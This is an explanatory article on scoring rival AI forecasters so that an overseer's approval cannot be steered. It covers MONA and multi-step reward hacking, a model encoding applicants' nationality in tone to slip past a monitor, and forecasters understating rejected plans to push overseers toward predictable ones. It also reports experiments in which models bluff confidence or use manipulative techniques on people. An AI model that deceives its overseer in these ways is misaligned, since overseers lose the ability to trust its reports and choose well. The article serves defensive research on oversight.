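# Using rival AI forecasters to protect an overseer's approval from manipulation

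## How an untrusted forecaster can steer an overseer's approval

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as writing code, placing orders or moving money, with little human help. The agent's overseer is the person or system that decides which of those actions to reward in training or permit in use. The most important effects of an action often appear long afterwards, and the overseer cannot wait for them. It therefore gives or withholds approval based on its judgement, before anyone knows the outcome, of how much the action improves future prospects.

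As agents take on work that people find hard to follow, an overseer may want a second AI system to forecast what an action will lead to. But an overseer who cannot check the agent's plan usually cannot check a forecast about it either, so the forecaster has considerable influence over whether the overseer approves the plan. A forecaster is untrusted if the overseer uses its predictions but cannot assume that it reports what it believes. Researchers have proposed making several such forecasters compete, by scoring each one relative to its rivals, having them debate, or having them trade in a market. How much this competition can help depends on how far a single forecaster can mislead the overseer without being caught, and on its reasons for doing so.

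Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to plan work on its pipes, and the agent proposes two plans. Plan A is to reline the oldest mains with a new material. Plan B is to leave the mains alone and lower the pressure in them. The overseer is the company's chief engineer, who can approve only one plan and cares only whether leakage falls below the legal limit within five years. After five years, the engineer will know the answer only for the approved plan.

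### Training on approval instead of outcomes

Approval has a central place in a training method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It is a change to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards whatever earns the largest total. At step *i*, the ordinary agent learns to pick the action that maximises

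$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the present action, the bracket holds the rewards that will follow, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later ones. Everything in the bracket is foresight, and the agent acquires it by finding out what pays.

A reward rarely captures exactly what the overseer wants. If the water company rewarded its agent for low meter readings in year five, the agent might learn to move the meters away from the worst pipes in year one. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. It is hard to catch because the first step can look harmless.

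MONA removes the bracket and puts the overseer's judgement in its place. The agent now maximises

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval. Moving the meters earns whatever the engineer thinks it is worth on the day, and nothing more when the readings come in. The agent can still follow long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

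One experiment shows why the foresight in an overseer's approval has to come from the overseer's judgement rather than from observed results. A language model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more warmly or more doubtfully depending on nationality, and to use that tone when making its decision. The monitor rarely flagged this. Under MONA, with the same rewards, nationality had no effect on the decisions. But when the researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision from each rewritten text and used the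 result as the approval, the model being trained again encoded nationality in its tone. When approval depends on observed results, the agent can learn whatever produces those results, even if the overseer doesn't understand it.

This protection can also keep an agent from learning good actions whose value the overseer can't foresee. During a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer with human foresight would have given that move little approval, so an agent under MONA would probably never have learned it. The better the overseer's foresight, the fewer such actions the agent misses, which is one reason to look for help with forecasting.

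MONA still leaves an agent with an incentive to control the overseer's approval. In the causal framework that Farquhar and colleagues use, an agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. They show in Theorem 3.1 that an ordinary agent has this incentive over every present and future state and reward, while a MONA agent has it only over the present state, the immediate reward and the present approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by making the overseer think that an action will turn out well, and MONA does not prevent manipulation that takes only one step. If the approval rests on a forecast, controlling the forecast is as good as controlling the reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an overseer who delegates to a stronger predictor takes on a new problem with the predictor's incentives.

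### What AI forecasters can offer

An overseer might accept that problem because AI forecasters have become very good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. A test of whether the top system, from Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data offered no reason to reject equal accuracy. The same test gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, which no identified AI system had done before. The institute cautions that it last collected human forecasts in 2024, and that the statistical extrapolation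 it uses to compare them with newer AI forecasts gets less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, criticised the result in *Not So Fast*, published the same month. It objected that the human forecasts came from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also doubted the choice of questions, since "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counted as a question of judgement even though climate records go a long way towards answering it. Finally, it raised the possibility that models copy market prices, noting that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

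The objection about old data is fair, but newer evidence has weakened it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, held in the same season. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935), compared with about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate open tournament that ended in September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The copying objection is harder to dismiss. No market trades on the company's pipes, so a forecaster that relies on market prices will be of little use to the chief engineer.

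Speed and cost may matter more than the last few points of accuracy, because an overseer who has to approve thousands of steps in training cannot send each one to a panel of experts. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies estimates that a language model does in half an hour the research that would take a person a week.

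Yet most of these results concern questions like "will this happen?" The engineer needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the company takes a given action. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected gradual improvement. Forecasts several years ahead have even less of a track record because researchers have not had time to see how they turn out.

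### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

Accuracy in a tournament measures a forecaster's ability, but not whether it will forecast honestly when something depends on the answer. The usual way to secure honesty is to score each forecast once the outcome is known, then reward or train the forecaster according to its score.

The two most common scores are the log score and the Brier score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 80 percent scores −0.223 if the event occurs and −1.609 if it does not, and a score closer to zero is better. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and the result (1 if that outcome happened, 0 if it did not), so smaller is better. The same forecast scores 0.08 if the event occurs and 1.28 if it does not.

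Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster who reports its true probabilities can expect at least as good a score as from any other report. If *S*(*p*, *q*) is the expected score for reporting *p* when the forecaster believes *q*, the condition is

$$S(q, q) \geq S(p, q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

and the rule is strictly proper if the truth beats every other report. Someone who believes that an event has an even chance can expect a log score of −0.693 from saying so, and −0.780 from claiming 70 percent.

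The guarantee holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. When it does, the forecast is a performative prediction. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the example of a newspaper, read by a bank's depositors, whose AI predicts whether the bank will suffer a run. In their model, three forecasts match the real probability of a run after people react to them: 10 percent, 60 percent and 90 percent. A forecaster that maximises its log score picks none of these. Their formula implies that its best report is about 97 percent, which makes the real probability about 94 percent. A forecast of 10 percent would have been accurate, and the bank would probably have survived. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the report with the best expected score almost never matches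 what the forecaster believes will follow from it.

Penalties for dishonesty reduce misreporting but don't eliminate it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits whose expected penalty grows with the size of the lie. Suppose that a forecast pulls the real probability halfway towards itself, and that the audit penalty is the square of the misstatement. Under one standard score, a forecaster that initially believes the probability is 70 percent does best to report 80 percent. Larger penalties bring the report closer to 70 percent, but no finite penalty makes it exactly 70, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

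### Why a single forecaster gains by lying

To limit the forecaster's influence, the chief engineer can ask for two separate conditional forecasts of leakage, one assuming the company carries out Plan A and one assuming it carries out Plan B. Because the forecaster affects leakage only through the engineer's decision, its forecasts can't change how much the pipes leak under either plan, but they can still change which plan the engineer chooses.

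The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed the consequence in 2010 with an example that *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates. Applied to the water company, the forecaster knows that leakage falls below the limit with probability 0.5 under Plan A and 0.25 under Plan B. The engineer follows the obvious rule of choosing the plan with the better forecast, which Othman and Sandholm call the max decision rule. The company then scores the forecast for that plan with the log score.

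| Reported chance under A | Reported chance under B | Plan approved | Real chance of success | Forecaster's expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.25 (true) | A | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (true) | B | 0.25 | −0.562 |
| 0.5 (true) | 0.6 (false) | B | 0.25 | −0.815 |

If the forecaster reports honestly, the engineer chooses Plan A, which has an even chance of success. Even chances are the hardest to score well on. If the forecaster instead reports a 0.2 chance of success for Plan A, the engineer chooses Plan B, whose outcome is easier to predict because it will probably fail. This improves the forecaster's score but halves the company's chance of success.

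The forecaster isn't penalized for lying about Plan A, because nobody carries out Plan A and so nobody scores that forecast. The third row of the table, which adds a different lie to the original example, shows that falsely praising Plan B would have the same effect on the engineer but would incur a large penalty, because the company does score the forecast for Plan B. A forecaster of this kind therefore steers the engineer by making the alternatives look worse. Its record doesn't reveal the lie, because every forecast that the company can check against events is honest.

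The forecaster has the same incentive to lie under the Brier score, where lower is better, because it expects 0.5 from honesty and 0.375 from the lie. Any strictly proper rule that treats the outcomes alike gives a better expected score when the odds are more lopsided, whether they favor success or failure. If the agent had a third plan with a 2 percent chance of success, the forecaster would do best to report 1 percent for the other two, so that the third looked best, and could expect a log score of −0.098. An engineer faced with three hopeless plans might reject them all, but doing nothing is also an action with its own forecast.

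Othman and Sandholm proved that when the overseer always takes the action that looks best (the max decision rule), no symmetric scoring rule makes it always in a single forecaster's interest to report truthfully on the best action and let the overseer take it. A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "leak" and "no leak" would not change the scores. Each known remedy relaxes at least one of the result's assumptions.

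Rewarding the forecaster according to how much the overseer values the result gives up symmetry. That may be sensible for a company with a single yes-or-no goal, but an overseer with many concerns would have to put a number on every possible outcome in advance. The difficulty of doing this is a large part of why AI systems are hard to align with human wishes. Another remedy is for the overseer to choose at random, giving every action some chance, so that it sometimes tries Plan A and can check a lie about it against the result. Hudson objects that people cannot credibly commit to occasionally taking a terrible action, and that if the chance is tiny, training needs an enormous amount of data before the lie shows up. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) adds the option of scoring the forecaster on a proxy that the decision does not affect, where one exists. Hudson proposes adding a second forecaster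 and scoring the two against each other.

Training a forecaster on past events does not reward it for influence, because its forecasts cannot change what has already happened. Hudson describes several ways it could still come to steer people's decisions. It might search through possible reports and choose the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep the systems with the best records, and so favour any that happen to steer people towards predictable choices. Or a model trained on history might continue to maximise its score in a setting where its forecasts do affect outcomes. These are arguments about what training could produce, and they are stronger for a forecaster that keeps learning from decisions it has influenced than for one that stopped learning before anyone consulted it.

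### Forecasters with aims of their own

The forecaster in the example doesn't care what happens to the pipes, so a plan that is sure to fail suits it as well as one that is sure to succeed. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) instead studies an expert who cares directly about which decision follows. The water company would be dealing with such an expert if its forecaster came from the firm that sells the lining material, or if training had left the forecaster with a goal that one of the plans would serve.

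The two motives can conflict, and a scoring scheme that removes the first may not remove the second. Suppose Plan B in the example now succeeds with probability 0.6 and Plan A still with 0.5. A forecaster that cares only about its score now has no reason to lie, because the better plan is also the more predictable one, with an expected score of −0.673 compared with −0.693 for Plan A. A forecaster with a stake in Plan A can still understate Plan B's chance of success, which lowers its expected score by only 0.02, a loss that almost any stake outweighs. Boutilier designed scoring rules that restore honesty for self-interested experts, but the overseer needs to know what the stake is to offset it, and with an untrusted AI system the overseer lacks that information.

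### Whether models mislead the people who rely on them

Recent experiments bear mostly on the second motive. In *The Confidence Game* (October 2026), Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti built a game in which an AI agent reports its confidence about a task and a user decides whether to delegate it. The agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version, because a user who believed the agent was honest would blame a failure on bad luck, and the agent could then bluff without penalty.

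The researchers next put a language model in the agent's place and told it the true probability of success for each task, which rules out honest error. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. With real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, the game doubled its overconfidence, from 0.096 to 0.192. The difference between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong answers fell by half, so its reports were also less informative. The researchers calculated that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the model distorted its reports would still suffer 71 percent of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

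The user in that study was a mathematical rule, but Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided cards. When the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 percent of its responses in the policy conversations contained at least one. When they instead gave it the hidden goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8 percent did.

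The effect on people varied with the subject. In the investment task, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did and led more participants to stake their own bonus money. On supplements, only the version instructed to manipulate reversed more opinions than the cards did. The participants were members of the public making small decisions, and the model had been told to take a side, so the study provides little evidence of how often a forecaster would mislead a professional overseer unprompted. The frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so an engineer who screened a forecaster's messages for scare tactics and false urgency could still approve the wrong plan.

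## Scoring forecasters against each other

A lone forecaster gains by making Plan A look bad because the plan that replaces it is easier to predict. Hudson removes this gain by asking two or more forecasters about the same plans and rewarding each one only for being more accurate than the others. A plan that is easier to predict makes all the forecasters more accurate, so one that steers the engineer towards it gains no advantage over the others.

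### Subtracting the rivals' accuracy

Each of *n* forecasters reports the chance of success for every plan. The engineer approves one of them, plan *a*, and the company later scores only the forecasts for that plan. Write $p_{i,a}$ for forecaster *i*'s report on plan *a*, $q_a$ for the real probabilities, and *S* for a strictly proper rule that treats the outcomes alike, such as the log score. Forecaster *i* can then expect

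$$S(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S(p_{j,a}, q_a)$$

The first term is the forecaster's own accuracy, and the second is the average accuracy of its rivals. This is called zero-sum scoring because the scores of the whole group add up to zero.

Forecaster *i* can't control what its rivals report, so for any given plan it faces an ordinary proper scoring rule minus a constant, and it does best by telling the truth. If the rivals know what it knows and report honestly, changing the plan doesn't help either, because whatever makes the new plan easier to predict raises both terms by the same amount. Hudson points out that, for the same reason, a forecaster gains nothing by making the future harder to predict.

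When forecasts disagree, the engineer needs a rule for deciding which to believe. Hudson's main result uses an optimistic decision rule, under which the engineer judges each plan by the most favourable forecast anyone has made for it, then approves the plan that looks best. This prevents one forecaster from blocking a good plan with a false warning.

Suppose the water company hires a second forecaster that also knows Plan A succeeds with probability 0.5 and Plan B with probability 0.25, and reports both probabilities honestly. The table shows the score the first forecaster can now expect under the log scoring rule.

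| First forecaster's report on A | First forecaster's report on B | Plan approved | First forecaster's score relative to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.25 (true) | A | 0 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (true) | A | −0.223 |
| 0.5 (true) | 0.6 (false) | B | −0.253 |

The lie in the second row no longer benefits the first forecaster. The engineer now also has the rival's honest forecast of 0.5 for Plan A and approves the plan despite the lie, so the company can check the lie against the outcome. The first forecaster scores −0.916 on Plan A and its rival scores −0.693. The first forecaster's net score is therefore −0.223, compared with 0 if it had been honest.

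Hudson describes patients in intensive care who have a 90 percent chance of dying without extra treatment and a 20 percent chance with it. A single forecaster does best by claiming that the treatment would push the risk above 90 percent. The hospital then withholds it, and the forecaster scores well for predicting deaths that the treatment would mostly have prevented. If a second forecaster reports the true 20 percent, an optimistic hospital gives the treatment, and a forecaster that claimed 95 percent ends up 1.91 points behind.

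### The main theorem and its proof

An equilibrium is a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by changing its own report alone. Hudson proves (Theorem 2) that honest reporting is an equilibrium under zero-sum scoring and the optimistic rule when there are at least two forecasters. There may be other equilibria, but in all of them the overseer takes the action they would have chosen if they had known the truth, and every forecaster is honest about that action. This does not contradict Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result, which concerns a single forecaster.

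The proof starts from the fact that no forecaster can expect a score above zero in equilibrium. With two forecasters, either can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other's reports, so each expects at least zero in equilibrium. Their scores add up to zero, so neither can expect more. Therefore, if any forecaster could get above zero by changing its report, the reports are not in equilibrium.

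Suppose a forecaster describes a plan as better than the best plan really is, for instance by giving Plan B a 60 percent chance. The engineer will then approve an overrated plan. A rival can tell the truth about that plan without changing the decision, because the engineer looks only at the most favourable forecast. The rival then outscores the exaggerator and gets more than zero, so the original reports were not an equilibrium.

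Suppose instead that no forecaster has exaggerated in this way, but one has understated how good Plan A, the best plan, is. A rival that reports truthfully on Plan A makes it rank first again, and the engineer approves it. The rival then outscores the forecaster that understated it, which again can't happen in equilibrium. So in equilibrium every forecaster reports truthfully on Plan A, and the engineer approves it.

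The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the real probabilities and acts alone. It also describes an equilibrium that training may or may not reach.

An engineer who is unwilling to ignore the more pessimistic forecasts can average the forecasts instead. Hudson shows that this also works with two forecasters, provided that the overseer's preference between two prospects never changes when the same third prospect is mixed into both. But averaging relies on the rival to retaliate against a lie, because an honest rival may not be enough to defeat it. Suppose the first forecaster gives Plan A a 1 percent chance and Plan B 27 percent, while the second honestly gives them 50 and 25 percent. The averages are 25.5 percent for A and 26 percent for B, so the engineer approves the worse plan, and the liar loses only about 0.001. The lie can't survive in equilibrium, because the second forecaster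 could have gained 1.61 by understating Plan B at 20 percent, which would have got Plan A approved and exposed the lie.

With three or more forecasters, one forecaster may not be able to shift the average enough for the best plan to be chosen, so bad equilibria become possible. Hudson fixes this by having the overseer occasionally leave a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average.

By a further theorem, any symmetric scoring rule that gives this guarantee whatever the overseer's preferences must have the zero-sum form above, plus an optional term that depends only on the rivals' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by default, so developers would have to build them in. The theorem does not cover rules that reward forecasters for results the overseer likes, because those rules are not symmetric.

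### Forecasts for plans that nobody carries out

Honesty about the approved plan now pays, but a forecaster still loses no points for misdescribing a plan that the engineer rejects.

A forecaster can underrate Plan B only so far. If the first forecaster gives it a 1 percent chance, the rival can overstate the chance at 51 percent to get the engineer to approve it. The rival's forecast is also poor, but it is enough better than the first to gain the rival about 0.46. In the water company's case, this threat rules out forecasts for Plan B below about 8 percent. Any forecast between 8 and 50 percent can persist in equilibrium, which is a wide range for a plan whose real chance is 25 percent. The limit also depends on the scoring rule, because the penalty for giving a possible outcome no chance is infinite under the log score but finite under the Brier score.

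This is a weakness for an overseer who trains an agent on approval. The agent may propose many actions, only one of which can be taken, and the overseer will want to base its approval of each action on the forecast for that action. Hudson warns that manipulated forecasts would be disastrous here because they would teach the agent to propose whatever is easiest to predict.

As one remedy, the overseer can choose an action the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. This gives the forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about every action, but only if they have perfect knowledge. If their forecasts are even slightly noisy, they will disagree about every action, and the overseer will choose more or less at random.

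Limited randomization is more practical. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, an overseer who randomizes with only one forecaster must give every action some chance and divide each score by the probability of the action taken, so that rarely tried actions count for more. With zero-sum scoring, the overseer needs to randomize only among actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth. The engineer could approve Plan A 98 percent of the time and Plan B 2 percent, and never approve a third plan that would shut off a district's water. Both forecasters would then have a strict incentive to be honest about A and B. They might still misstate how bad the third plan was, but the engineer would know it was too bad to consider.

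Hudson proves this for the optimistic rule under three conditions. Making a plan look better must never rule it out, making a plan look worse must never rule out a different one, and forecasts for a plan that stays ruled out must not affect the chances of the other plans.

### Searching among many plans

"Reline the oldest mains" leaves many details open, such as which streets come first and which contractor does the work. A forecaster might influence those details even if its forecast for the plan as a whole is honest. Describing plans more precisely would fix this, but covering everything the company could do might then require thousands of plans.

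Hudson proposes that, instead of asking about every plan, the engineer split the plans into two halves and ask what will happen if the final choice comes from each half. The engineer keeps the half with the better predicted outcome and repeats the process, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 plans. The incentives hold because the last comparison is between two single plans, where the main theorem applies. Forecasters can foresee its result, so a forecast for a pair of plans is a forecast for the better one, and the same reasoning works back to the first split.

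In principle one comparison is enough. The engineer asks a separate forecaster, scored in the ordinary way, which plan the search would end with, and then compares that plan with all the others taken together. Both methods are hard for the forecasters, which have to predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made yet.

### What happened in training

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated overseer with randomly generated preferences read the forecasts optimistically and chose better-looking actions more often, but never ruled out any action completely.

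Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting it to improve its score. Hudson made these adjustments account for how each forecast changed the overseer's choice, which rewards manipulation directly and makes the test demanding. One group of models trained on accuracy alone. A second trained on accuracy relative to a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In a third, each model produced two slightly different forecasts by randomly switching off parts of its network (a technique called dropout), and the two competed.

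The models trained on plain accuracy became the most accurate about the actions the overseer actually chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and from that point the overseer's results stopped improving. Manipulation was self-reinforcing because the worse a model's forecast for an action, the more it gained from making sure the overseer avoided that action, and the less incentive it had to correct the forecast. Both zero-sum versions became more accurate on every measure, and the overseer's results kept improving.

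A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared zero-sum training with removing the reward for influence, which resembles training only on historical data. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward. Competing with a slightly different forecast from the same model removed manipulation faster and more thoroughly, and left the overseer better off. Hudson suggests that small differences help because the more accurate forecast gains when the overseer chooses the relevant action, which restarts training where it had stalled.

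The results held up when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, added forecasters, trained the models on historical data first, or limited the overseer to the better half of the actions. But the networks were tiny, and the competing forecasts came from a single model. The overseer also chose at random, so the main experiments did not test the theorem's harder case, in which the overseer always takes the best-looking action and never learns what the others would have led to.

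### Whether one recommender and one predictor would do

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead propose decision scoring rules, which reward the forecaster for the outcome the overseer wants. The water company could give a single forecaster a share that pays out if leakage falls below the limit. The forecaster would then recommend Plan A, because that gives its share the best chance of paying out. If the company also sells more shares at rising prices, the forecaster will stop buying when the price matches the plan's real chance of success, so the number it buys reveals that chance.

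They prove that a single forecaster can't be given a strict incentive to reveal much more than its recommendation and the recommendation's expected value to the overseer. Any further reward for accuracy about outcomes would tempt the forecaster to recommend something predictable. This limit doesn't matter if the overseer cares only about success, but an engineer who also wants to know about cost, water quality and closed roads would learn only one overall figure.

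Oesterheld's first comment on Hudson's proposal was that it closely resembles a set of conditional prediction markets, in which traders bet on what will follow from each action. He saw two important differences. The first is that organizers often subsidize such markets, in effect paying traders to improve on a starting forecast. If that forecast is 50 percent for both plans, a trader who knows the truth can earn nothing on Plan A, where the forecast is already right, and 0.131 on Plan B, so the trader wants the engineer to choose Plan B. Without the subsidy, this preference disappears. The second difference is that Hudson's proposal uses the optimistic rule, while a market price is closer to an average of the forecasts. In a market, a trader who drives down the price of the best action may therefore prevent anyone from testing it.

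He then asked why an overseer with two equally informed forecasters would need zero-sum scoring. One forecaster could recommend a plan and earn a reward in proportion to how well it turns out. The other could predict the plan's results and earn an ordinary proper score. The recommender's reward doesn't depend on how predictable the results are, and the predictor doesn't choose the plan, so both have reason to be honest, even if they know different things.

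Hudson objects that rewarding the recommender brings back the problem of putting a value on outcomes. Zero-sum scoring needs only a record of what happened. Rewarding the recommender can also go wrong if the outcome affects the overseer's values or ability to report them. For example, a recommender whose reward depends on the engineer's satisfaction in five years gains from any plan that leaves the engineer satisfied, even by deception.

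Oesterheld answered that his scheme requires less of the overseer, who only has to rate the one outcome that occurs. Under Hudson's scheme, the overseer has to compare entire probability distributions, which can be enormous, before any outcome occurs. People make systematic mistakes about risk, so forecasters would have an incentive to find plans whose distributions look good. Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the whole range of possible outcomes than to let a formula determine the choice. Oesterheld replied that an overseer could choose that way under either scheme.

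Hudson later conceded much of this point. He wrote that people already have trouble evaluating distributions over ten or more outcomes, and sometimes over fewer, and suggested that two AI systems could take turns grouping the outcomes for the overseer, in a process similar to debate. Oesterheld conceded that his scheme suits an overseer who wants the best result on average, while zero-sum scoring also works for one with unusual attitudes to risk. This advantage may be small, since *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a single expert can be led to recommend the preferred action for a broad class of preferences.

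Oesterheld's scheme looks simpler and more robust for the water company, which has one measurable goal. The case for zero-sum scoring is stronger when the overseer cares about many things and can't reduce them to a number, though the forecasts are also hardest to interpret in that situation.

### When forecasters know different things

Zero-sum scoring removes a forecaster's incentive to steer the engineer's choice only if the rivals are equally good at predicting every plan. Otherwise, a forecaster gains by steering the engineer towards whichever plan gives it the biggest lead.

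Suppose the second forecaster knows nothing about pipes and reports 50 percent for both plans, and the engineer averages the forecasts. If the first forecaster is honest, the engineer approves Plan A and both score zero. If it instead tells the lie that would also benefit a lone forecaster, claiming a 20 percent chance for Plan A, the averages become 35 percent for A and 37.5 percent for B. The engineer then approves Plan B, and the first forecaster comes out 0.131 ahead.

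The optimistic rule prevents that lie, but it can let an honest mistake decide which plan is approved. Suppose the second forecaster is right about Plan A but honestly overestimates Plan B's chances at 55 percent. The optimistic engineer believes it and approves Plan B. The first forecaster can't change this by telling the truth about Plan B, because the engineer uses only the higher forecast. It could get Plan A approved by exaggerating that plan's chances, but it has no incentive to, since it expects to win by 0.186 if Plan B goes ahead. An optimistic overseer is always exposed to whichever forecaster overestimates a plan the most, and adding forecasters makes such an error more likely.

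Hudson tried to extend the theorem to forecasters with private information. He told the project's funders, on the Manifund page *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, that he had not succeeded and thought a solution was unlikely to exist without unrealistic assumptions.

A theorem by Oesterheld and Conitzer helps explain why. It concerns which reward schemes always lead to the best action when experts have private information. If the other experts' reports leave open what a given expert might believe, that expert's reward has to follow a decision scoring rule, which never lets an expert gain from the failure of the overseer's project. Under zero-sum scoring, a forecaster can gain from a failure that it predicted better than its rivals. Hudson's theorem avoids the conflict by assuming that everyone knows the same things, so that one honest report reveals what the others believe.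 Without that assumption, zero-sum scoring can't guarantee the best choice in general.

His workaround is to use one model for both forecasters, with different parts switched off, as in the experiments. The two then have the same information and nearly the same skill, and the company avoids the cost of training a second model. Manifund also records that differences in information had no effect in the simulated world. That is encouraging, but those differences came from dropout within a single network and were probably much smaller than those between two companies' models. A drawback of using a single model is that neither forecaster can fill gaps in the other's knowledge.

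Hudson's theorem also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. A lone forecaster with a stake in Plan A could get it approved over a slightly better Plan B by understating Plan B's 60 percent chance, which would lower its score by 0.02. An honest rival and an optimistic engineer would defeat that lie. But the forecaster could instead put Plan A at 61 percent when its real chance is 50, which would lower its score by only 0.025. Competition therefore barely increases the loss of score from manipulating the decision.

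*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) notes that mechanisms for scoring forecasts that guide decisions do not reveal an expert's private stake in the action. It designs a contract that reveals both the stake and the belief. The contract requires the overseer to pay the expert extra, and this cost distorts the overseer's own decision.

A forecaster that can act on the world raises a similar problem because, as Hudson accepts, it could outscore its rivals by making its own predictions come true. For example, a forecaster with access to the company's valves could predict a failure that nobody else expected and then cause it. His scheme therefore suits systems that can only report.

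### Other routes since 2025

Later work has mostly looked for ways to get honest forecasts from a single forecaster. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) presents theory that first appeared in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Boeken shows that when some outcomes are harder to predict than others, ordinary proper scores can fail to elicit correct forecasts even for the action the overseer takes, and offers two repairs.

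The first approach adds a small reward for accuracy to a larger reward for good results. If the accuracy reward is smaller than the difference in value between the best action and the next best, the forecaster will never give up the best action for a more predictable one. It will then honestly report the full distribution of outcomes for the best action, which goes beyond what Oesterheld and Conitzer thought possible in general. However, the overseer has to know roughly how large the difference in value is.

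The second repair scores a forecaster by its distance from the real probability, so the forecaster no longer loses points for choosing a plan that is hard to predict. Zero-sum scoring does something similar, because an honest rival's score shows how well anyone could have done. Boeken estimates the real probability from repeated observations and needs at least two observations for each action taken. A company could therefore do without the rival if it relined the mains in many similar districts, but not if it made a single irreversible choice.

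Others have changed the question or the training. Schitter and Abriola (2025) model a market of forecasters whose predictions influence the event, and study how far each forecaster's best report can depart from the true probability. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) replaces the single answer with a set of values when a question has several self-fulfilling answers, so that the forecaster can't pick whichever one suits it.

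*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious alternative, which is to train a predictor on a fixed body of data so that the effects of its forecasts never influence its training. The data would separate facts from claims that people have made, to keep the predictor from adopting human aims. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that such a predictor would have no stake in what happens, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. If it worked, this would deal with forecasters that have aims of their own, a problem that zero-sum scoring does not address. But they have only set out requirements for separating facts from claims, and do not yet have a finished method.

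Hudson doubts that training only on data that a forecast can't affect will teach a model how to behave when its forecasts do have effects. He would mix in practice decisions with zero-sum scores, using simple AI overseers to make the decisions because human ones would cost too much. He acknowledges that the model might then learn to be honest only in the practice cases, but considers that a somewhat unnatural way for it to generalize.

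## Having forecasters debate before the overseer

Zero-sum scoring has to wait for the outcome of the approved plan, but a debate can be scored as soon as it ends. The forecasters argue opposing sides, and the one that convinces the judge wins. The judge may be the overseer or a weaker AI model, and knows less than the debaters.

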